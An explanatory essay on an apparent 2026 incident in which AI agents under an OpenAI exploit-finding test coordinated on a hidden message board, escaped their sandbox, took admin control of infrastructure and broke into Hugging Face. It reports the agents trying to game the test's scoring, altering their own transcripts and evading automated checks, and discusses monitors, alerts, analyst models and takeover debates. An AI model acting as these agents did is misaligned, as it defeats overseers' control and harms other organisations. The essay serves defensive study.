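In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have examined the agents' records. This is one of the few cases where readers can check how reliably the defenders' alerts, or the lack of them, indicated what the attackers were doing at the time.

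The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks found one another while looking for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

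| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages at OpenAI | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this, and some of the notes |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
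| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | A second alert led OpenAI to discover the takeover |
| 8 July | Started a new message board | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Worked inside Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| 16 July | Still active at OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose AI was responsible |
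| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | Stopped, as OpenAI blocked the test | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same agents |

### The alerts before the break-in

The agents began communicating without permission during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent needed a file that was missing from its task, so it left a note in the software store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and started adding their own.

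Later reports that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face from 13 May come from a paragraph in OpenAI's report. That day, an agent that needed the same missing file guessed that Hugging Face might have it. It searched the site and tried a user's access token that somebody had already exposed online. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, does not include this event. The search was for a single file, and OpenAI lists it among earlier events, not as part of the July attack. On 26 May, other agents used exposed tokens to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the break-in either.

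The alert of 27 June is more troubling. A monitoring tool detected a machine scanning the research network, and investigators traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The telemetry was accurate and the investigators interpreted it correctly, but they seem to have treated an explanation for the activity as a reason not to worry. Unlike the triage models that closed alerts after searches that found nothing, the investigators had found a great deal, but the activity looked harmless because it came from the company's own test.

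The investigators' most important finding also did not reach the managers who most needed it, although nobody had altered a report. After the second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaw they had used. But according to OpenAI, the message board and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were communicating through the store again.

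The next alert that OpenAI describes came on 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it and had broken into another company, so anyone at OpenAI who took the lack of alerts as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

Part of the reason was that OpenAI had used its existing monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, mostly on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like these. As in Sophos' cases of missing logs, the monitors weren't receiving the telemetry they needed.

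OpenAI has since extended this monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and detecting a known attack is weak evidence that the system would detect a new one.

### What Hugging Face saw

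Hugging Face did better, though it had no warning and no access to the agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts through the company's security telemetry. The system exposed the intruders by connecting several signals, none of which gave them away alone.

The agents first extracted data from a production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, about 58 hours later. In less than 13 of those hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

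Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and outside investigators could not determine why. The agents that were still running downloaded private source code early the next day. A defender watching the telemetry might have wrongly concluded from the drop that the attack was over.

Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It starts earlier because it includes the agents' preparations on a machine outside Hugging Face, which they had taken over and used as a base. While expelling the agents, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine.

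These logs were useful but may have been altered, because the agents had full control of the machine that held them. Hugging Face therefore matched the logged actions with records from its own servers. An action invented in the agents' logs would have had no match in Hugging Face's records, and an action deleted from one set of records might still have appeared in the other. The comparison can't reveal actions missing from both, so the 17,600 actions recovered may not be all of them.

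In the first public notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had verified its published software packages as clean. As far as anyone knows, that was right. But OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents had changed a private source code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, though it never reached a release. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that shipping no unauthorised package is different from nobody having had the access to change one. A manager who took "verified clean" to mean that the agents could not change the code would have believed something Hugging Face had not claimed.

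### Matching records in two companies

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but not which one. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still at work on its systems at the time.

The 19 July alert was about unusual activity by accounts connected with the software store. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison calls this his favourite detail, because it was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also included that storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

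These matches are very strong evidence because a credential is a long random string, and two investigations would almost never find the same one by chance. The records also belonged to different companies. By 19 July the agents controlled some of OpenAI's systems but had lost access to Hugging Face's, so they could no longer change both sets of records to agree on a false story. Each company held part of the evidence for days without seeing what it meant.

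OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC. The alert was fully trustworthy because the agents didn't yet have the credentials that the tool's sensors used, and they could do nothing about it once people had received it. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including those credentials. OpenAI doesn't report that they used the credentials, but from then until responders began stopping the test at 17:37, a lack of alerts from that tool would have been much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong than it had been that morning.

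### Checking whether the agents' records were complete

Three researchers from outside both companies made the most thorough check of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

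The team worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

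OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It had selected these with a much simpler rule, which picked up any agent whose transcript mentioned the board. The team drew another 100 messages and got these results:

- For 93 messages, they found the exact action that posted the message.
- For 6, they found the agent but not the action.
- For 1, they found neither.

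If one message in a random sample of 100 has no known author, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4.7% of all the messages have no known author. This roughly supports Wijk and colleagues' view that the agents in their transcripts account for well over 95% of activity on the board. They estimate that the transcripts contain slightly over 90% of what those agents did. The rest is missing because restarts erased small parts of many transcripts and others ended too early.

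This is a good test for other investigators to copy. It compares records from two different systems, so a missing transcript shows up as a message without an author. It also helps establish who wrote each message, since anybody with access to the board could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally posting as another. After tracing messages to the agents that wrote them, the team became much more confident that each name usually belonged to one agent.

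However, the test would miss an agent that never posted, or whose messages someone deleted before OpenAI copied the board, because the sample could not include anything it wrote. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts also shows how easily an honest search can leave out most of the evidence. The investigators discovered the omission only because they could compare the selection with a second record.

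### The altered transcripts

Nearly all the transcripts were available, but they were not entirely accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts as small, obvious tests.

That amounts to at least 96 transcripts. The team learned of the alterations only on its third visit, after it had sent OpenAI several versions of its report. An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had missed them. The search designed to find tampering also missed several cases that the team knew about from other work, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

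Wijk and colleagues looked for more extensive tampering and found none, but they admit that sufficiently skilled tampering might leave no trace. They doubt this happened, mainly because the tests they saw were far cruder than undetectable tampering would have to be. If the agents had progressed from one to the other, the team would expect to see some attempts of intermediate quality. They also saw no messages in which agents announced such a success, although they did not search for these thoroughly.

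This argument is fairly strong for a group of agents that developed its methods in public. Suppose ten agents had each made one alteration of intermediate quality, and the search had a 50% chance of detecting each one. If the misses were independent, the search would miss all ten about once in a thousand times, though correlated misses would make that more likely. The argument would be much weaker for a single, very capable attacker that worked out its method in private and used it once.

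The agents' written reasoning also helped the investigators. The agents altered the record of their actions but left this reasoning alone, and they often explained in it what they were doing. The transcript therefore contained both the false entry and an account of how it got there. The team searched for attempts to disguise the reasoning and found no evidence of any.

OpenAI describes the tampering differently, writing that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Its staff had read drafts of the outside report by then, so they may mean that the monitors use a different log from the transcripts OpenAI handed over. In that case, comparing the two would show what the agents changed. If the monitors use the same transcripts, the statements conflict, and the outside team's count is the more specific evidence.

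Wijk and colleagues list several other things that they could not rule out:

- **Changes to the message board.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The team thinks changes unlikely, because every attempt to delete messages that it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to make them. But it had no transcripts from after 13 July, so it couldn't check.
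- **Later changes to the transcripts.** Many agents wanted to edit records of what they had already done. None succeeded by 13 July as far as the team could tell, but the takeover of more OpenAI systems in the following days might have given them new ways to do it.
- **Conversations elsewhere.** Some agents also communicated through other services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the software store.

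A hash of the board, taken on 13 July and stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have removed most of the doubt about later changes to the board. Nobody thought to make one, presumably because they didn't expect the board to become evidence.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To check the estimates, they asked OpenAI for the recorded times of 20 actions and found errors of at most a few minutes. In a larger test the median error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was wrong by about nine hours. The estimates are therefore reliable for ordering events over a day, but may not be reliable enough to show which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart.

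### An analyst that had joined the attack

People could not have read this evidence in the time available. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person around 100 hours to read. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

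GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators could not use that model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

Wijk and colleagues noticed many ordinary mistakes in the analyst's work. It left a large amount of data out of an early version of one chart, and nobody realised for some time. It also once invented differences between two sets of data. They believe that a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

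More worryingly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another copy of Sol to review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too bad. Wijk and colleagues have no specific evidence that either copy meant to mislead them.

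They say their investigation was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis." They did not catch Sol lying but are not confident they would have. They also worry that reading hundreds of transcripts of models cooperating against their instructions might have made the analyst more inclined to do the same.

This damages some findings more than others. When Sol reported that a transcript had been altered, or that a certain action had posted a certain message, it gave a location that a person could open and read. The team checked as many of these as it could, so a dishonest analyst would have had trouble inventing many cases, though it might have hidden some.

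The negative findings are less reliable. Sol, a copy of one of the models under investigation, searched all the transcripts for agents trying to deceive humans and reported that such reasoning was rare and weak. It also found only three to six cases of an agent even considering whether to warn a human. To check that Sol didn't miss a lot of deception, someone would have to read the transcripts, which is the task the team had given to Sol. The finding that there was little deception of humans therefore depends on Sol's reading.

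The finding about the agents' motive has the same weakness. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They based this partly on Sol's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol classified about 60 as chiefly interested in the scoring and about 30 as chiefly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked, so their account is probably better. But they had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

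A model from another developer would have been a useful second reader. Strong models share many mistakes, but this one would at least have had no copies of itself among the attackers. OpenAI would have had to let it process some of the company's most confidential data, and might well have refused. An easier precaution would have been to plant some altered transcripts and count how many Sol reported. The team could then have estimated how often Sol missed something through ordinary error, though a deceptive analyst might have recognised the test.

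Hugging Face ended up analyzing the attack with a model from a different developer than the attackers' almost by accident. It first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese developer, on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody at Hugging Face knew yet which model was behind the attack, so if an OpenAI model had accepted the work, a model closely related to the attackers might have analyzed the evidence without anyone realizing it. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

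### From the investigators to the public

OpenAI also had to review the outside report before anyone else could read it. The agreement let OpenAI remove any information that was not already public, and OpenAI also asked for changes in emphasis and tone. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the published report paraphrases the rest.

Wijk and colleagues handled this about as well as they could. They mark where OpenAI removed something, and they state at the top of their report that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't verify any of this directly, but METR and Redwood depend on their reputations for independence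 and would have a lot to lose if someone at OpenAI later showed their statement about omissions to be false.

### Whom the agents were trying to fool

The agents were highly skilled at some things. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and broke into a company with a capable security team. But they were not superhuman overall, and they made some basic mistakes.

The agents' largest mistake was believing that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not earned. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks within hours of starting the board, but hundreds of them then spent days trying to get past this check, which led to the altered transcripts. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

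The agents also disabled some of their own runs with careless experiments, made confident predictions that were wrong, and sometimes undid each other's work. Near the end they started signing important messages so others could tell who sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents often thought about how to get around automated security checks that blocked their next step, but they rarely meant to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found only weak examples of agents trying to avoid human attention, such as bland descriptions on malicious files, with the caveat that Sol did the searching. The agents kept their plans on a board that hundreds of other agents could read, and wrote down their reasons as they went.

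The investigators' success is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do against an attacker that expects an investigation. Their two best sources were a frank record of the agents' reasoning and a shared archive of their plans, and they could not have counted on having either with such an attacker.

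## Deciding what to do when the all-clear cannot be checked

A manager who can't check whether an all-clear is true still has to decide whether to keep the network running. Published responses range from rewording the report, which costs almost nothing, to moving the most valuable systems into a building with no outside connections.

### Claiming less

"No intrusion found" leads readers to believe more than any monitor can establish. A security team could instead write: "We searched last week's logs from 212 of our 240 servers for 4,000 known signatures and found no match. The hash of the logs is the same as the one our auditor holds." Another person can check each part of this statement. It doesn't make the network safer, but the manager now knows that nobody searched 28 servers and that the search could not have found an attack that matched none of the known signatures.

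Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that covered less than the company believed. In July, an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet by mistake. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems. But the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

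The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This second search is much more convincing than the first because it covered a far wider range of tests. But finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search, since one that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Another weakness is that Claude was reading transcripts of Claude.

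### Looking somewhere the intruder can't reach

A second source of evidence costs more, because somebody has to run it with separate accounts and equipment. Even a poor one is worth having if the intruder can't tamper with it, as the earlier example of a source that misses 40% of intrusions showed. Some of these sources already exist. A company's internet provider can count the data leaving the building, and if its count is far higher than the company's own, one of them is wrong. In July 2026, Hugging Face's records were a second source of evidence for OpenAI, though neither company had planned it.

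OpenAI has since begun adding tripwires based on deception. A simple one is a password that opens nothing and that no employee has reason to use. An attempt to use it nearly always signals a real intrusion, so analysts have time to investigate every one. If nobody tries it, analysts learn much less, because an intruder may never have found it or may have guessed it was a trap.

### Acting as if someone is inside

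If no available evidence settles the matter, the defender can behave as though a break-in has happened. That means replacing passwords, keys and access tokens, and perhaps rebuilding machines from copies known to be good. Let $p$ be the chance of an intrusion after the all-clear, $L$ the loss an unnoticed intruder would cause, $s$ the share of that loss the action would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the action. Acting is worthwhile on average if

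$$p \, s \, L > C$$

Suppose an intruder would cost a company $100 million. Replacing every credential costs $50,000 and would prevent 30% of the loss, so it pays if the probability of an intrusion, $p$, is above about 0.17%. A full rebuild costs $2 million and would prevent 80% of the loss, so it pays if $p$ is above 2.5%. In the earlier example of 20,000 networks, an all-clear left a 0.05% chance of an intrusion if no intruder could dictate the report, and 0.54% if half of them could. The company should do nothing in the first case and replace its credentials in the second. It would need further reason for suspicion before rebuilding. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but rough guesses will often be enough because the two thresholds are far apart.

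Hugging Face's response went beyond the damage it could prove. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens too. That seems right, given that intruders had been in its production systems for more than two days.

According to OpenAI, staff took the software store offline on 5 July and had the first rebuilt version running at 01:16 UTC the next day. Early that afternoon, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed, which must have suggested that the rebuild had worked. But at 00:06 on 8 July the agents were back on the internet, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

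In the second lapse, on 19 July, agents running on a different research model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. The later agents could issue themselves new credentials at any time, so, as OpenAI notes, they didn't need to keep a hidden program running. A scan for hostile programs could have given an accurate all-clear while the agents still had a way to get in.

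The next day, staff responded much more broadly. They removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They wiped the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. They also removed the software store from that environment, which was the surest way to deal with undiscovered flaws in it.

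OpenAI has also shifted the burden of proof to those who want a test to continue. On 27 June, its staff let the test continue because they could explain the alert. Now, if a serious alert reaches the on-call teams and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. Pausing by default is a good rule for research, where a false alarm wastes some hours of computing. A hospital could not apply it to its patient records, so it would need to decide in advance which systems it can safely stop.

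### What a rebuild has to trust

A rebuild replaces doubtful software with a copy from somewhere else, so the defender has to trust that copy and whatever delivers it. If the package store is compromised, rebuilding servers from it could reinstall the intruder's software. This was a risk in July, when agents had replaced a trusted package in the store's cache with their own software. Any machine that fetched the package afterwards could have installed the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

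Backups have a similar problem, because last month's backup may well contain whatever the defender is trying to remove. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intruder went undetected for 122 days. A copy made in 2023 and locked away since can't contain anything planted by a 2026 model, but its software still has the flaws that researchers have published since. The team has to install three years of updates before connecting it to anything, and those updates come from outside, so they could also be compromised.

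If staff change passwords on machines the intruder still controls, the intruder gets the new passwords. Staff should therefore prepare clean machines first, including the laptops they will use for the job, and issue new credentials from those. Wiping a disk does not change the firmware, so a defender who suspects the firmware has to replace the hardware or trust the manufacturer's tool for restoring the firmware.

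A report that the rebuild is complete is also an all-clear. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down. Six days later, somebody found another, low-traffic version of the model and shut that down too. The first report was wrong, though nobody had tampered with it, because the list of things to shut down was incomplete, as Anthropic's list of transcripts had been.

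### Limits that don't depend on an alarm

The most expensive response is to arrange the network so that an undetected intruder can't do much. The best-known standard for AI companies comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It sets out five security levels for protecting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and defines each level by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

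| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | A thousand experts, years, up to $1 billion |

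The scale estimates attackers' skill from their people and money, which worked while skill was expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened network cost $168, well within the budget the scale gives an amateur. For AI attackers, the levels are still useful as lists of precautions, but the budgets no longer indicate who can get past those precautions.

The closest thing to a successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force of security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. It concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, so that companies can reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, the network that holds the most advanced models has no outside connection. The weights sit in a further enclosure, where a program can run only after staff have tested and signed it. Links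 between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one is not enough to expose the traffic.

Their most useful idea for a defender who doubts the all-clear is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure. It is meant to hold even if every other measure has failed. To see how it works, take a model whose weights fill a trillion bytes and a link that can carry 100 kilobits a second. Sending the weights out would take

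$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^5\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds}$$

or about two and a half years. Nobody has to notice the intruder for this to work.

In well under a minute, the same link would carry the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI. A page describing a new training method would take less than a second. A speed limit therefore protects only large files such as model weights, and the defender needs another safeguard for small ones. A later RAND report extends the five levels to ideas such as training methods, and finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

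Thiergart and colleagues count an AI that works against its own company as a distinct kind of insider, but this version of their draft has no measures aimed specifically at one. That is a large gap, though they expect many of the defences against states to help. They also say nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content in incoming data when the attacker is sophisticated, so they require companies to isolate the data until software and a person have checked it.

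RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built centres that use one-way links and mathematically verified components. RAND says builders could start today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because the software stays fixed, an intruder has fewer chances to slip something in with an update, but the owner also has fewer chances to repair flaws. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, and doesn't expect most users to accept the restrictions. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* suggests that the US government pay for much of the groundwork through a national programme, so that companies have the option of level 5 if they come to need it.

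### When the reassurance comes from the attacker's limits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's own models might cause a catastrophe, for instance by secretly working against it. The report rates the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as low. This is an all-clear about a possible intruder that already has an account. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, one of Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's 2026 summary, points out that the previous rating was "very low", and that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time.

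Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

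This was a light review based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limits of models at that time.

Their reasoning resembles Axelsson's remark that silence is no cause for concern when intrusions are rare. Most of the reassurance comes from that rarity rather than from the silence. The table shows how much this matters for two hypothetical sets of methods that never raise a false alarm, one of which misses 5% of dangerous models and the other 70%.

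| Chance of danger before testing | After an all-clear from the good methods | After an all-clear from the poor methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 15% |

While the models are weak, both all-clears leave a risk below 1%, so a reader might not care which methods produced them. If the models become capable enough to raise the starting chance to 20%, an all-clear from the poor methods leaves a 15% risk, even though its wording hasn't changed. The miss rate will probably rise too, because a more capable model can hide more. An organisation that has relied on such reports for years without trouble will have had no warning of the increased risk.

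The defender therefore has to measure the attacker's capabilities separately, which is getting harder. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, which would mean that the warning came months late and from outside the company.

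Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that anyone can properly audit such claims yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is about the loss of human control over AI, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. A manager with an ordinary all-clear has a milder version of the same problem. If the all-clear is convincing only because this year's attackers would probably have left traces, it should have an expiry date.

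### Whether defence can hold at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that no monitoring would hold against a mind far beyond human intelligence. They compare it to playing a strong chess program, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the program's moves. They say AI safety resembles computer security, among other hard engineering problems, because attackers look for the unusual cases that designers overlooked. People can also test their defences only on AIs too weak to defeat them, and the defences must then work the first time against an AI that could. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts are a small, practical instance of this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such an AI.

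Erland Wittkotter made a narrower argument in a series of forum posts about "Hacker-AI" in 2022. He expected an AI that finds software flaws to become a "digital ghost" that the owner of an infected computer could neither detect nor remove. His pessimism was limited to ordinary computers that have to guard themselves, and he proposed separate security hardware that would let a computer run only known software.

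In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take almost the opposite view to Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that even the most intelligent AI can't do what is mathematically impossible, so people should have AIs design software and hardware with proofs of safety, then check those proofs with simple programs they can trust. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects computer security to favour the defender in the long run. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects to a well-known takeover scenario because the leading AI in it improves enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change. He thinks defenders would use strong AI to remove flaws from their own systems.

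These writers disagree about whether a sufficiently clever attacker will always find a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro think careful builders can remove every flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the attacker can work on the machine itself, of which a proof covers only a description. The record of seL4 supports both views, since no functional errors have been found in its proved code but some defects have been found in its assumptions about hardware.

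How far each side is right probably depends on the system. A one-way optical link gives an attacker very little to exploit, while an office network with thousands of programs, old equipment and tired employees gives it a great deal, and the network's all-clear may well be worthless against a much better attacker. Buterin's hope also requires defenders to get the strong models in time. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about this year's weaknesses in cryptography before making them public, as he would want. But Hugging Face found that the leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company.

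People also disagree about what happens after a failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a defender should worry less about catching every intruder and more about being able to carry on and recover after missing one.

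The case for resilience depends on the damage being repairable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first failure against a superhuman AI would leave nobody to recover. The evidence so far favours resilience, though it all comes from weaker attackers. After the DigiNotar break-in, browser makers stopped accepting the company's certificates within days and the web went on working, but DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the news. OpenAI and Hugging Face both rebuilt and carried on, although rebuilding cannot undo the copying of source code.

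A manager can't determine what a superhuman AI could do, but can find out how much of the damage to the company could be repaired. Staff could list everything an intruder might do in 122 unnoticed days that no backup would undo, such as publishing patients' records or copying a model's weights. Speed limits, two-person approval and one-way links are worthwhile on the systems where those things could happen, whatever the monitor reports.
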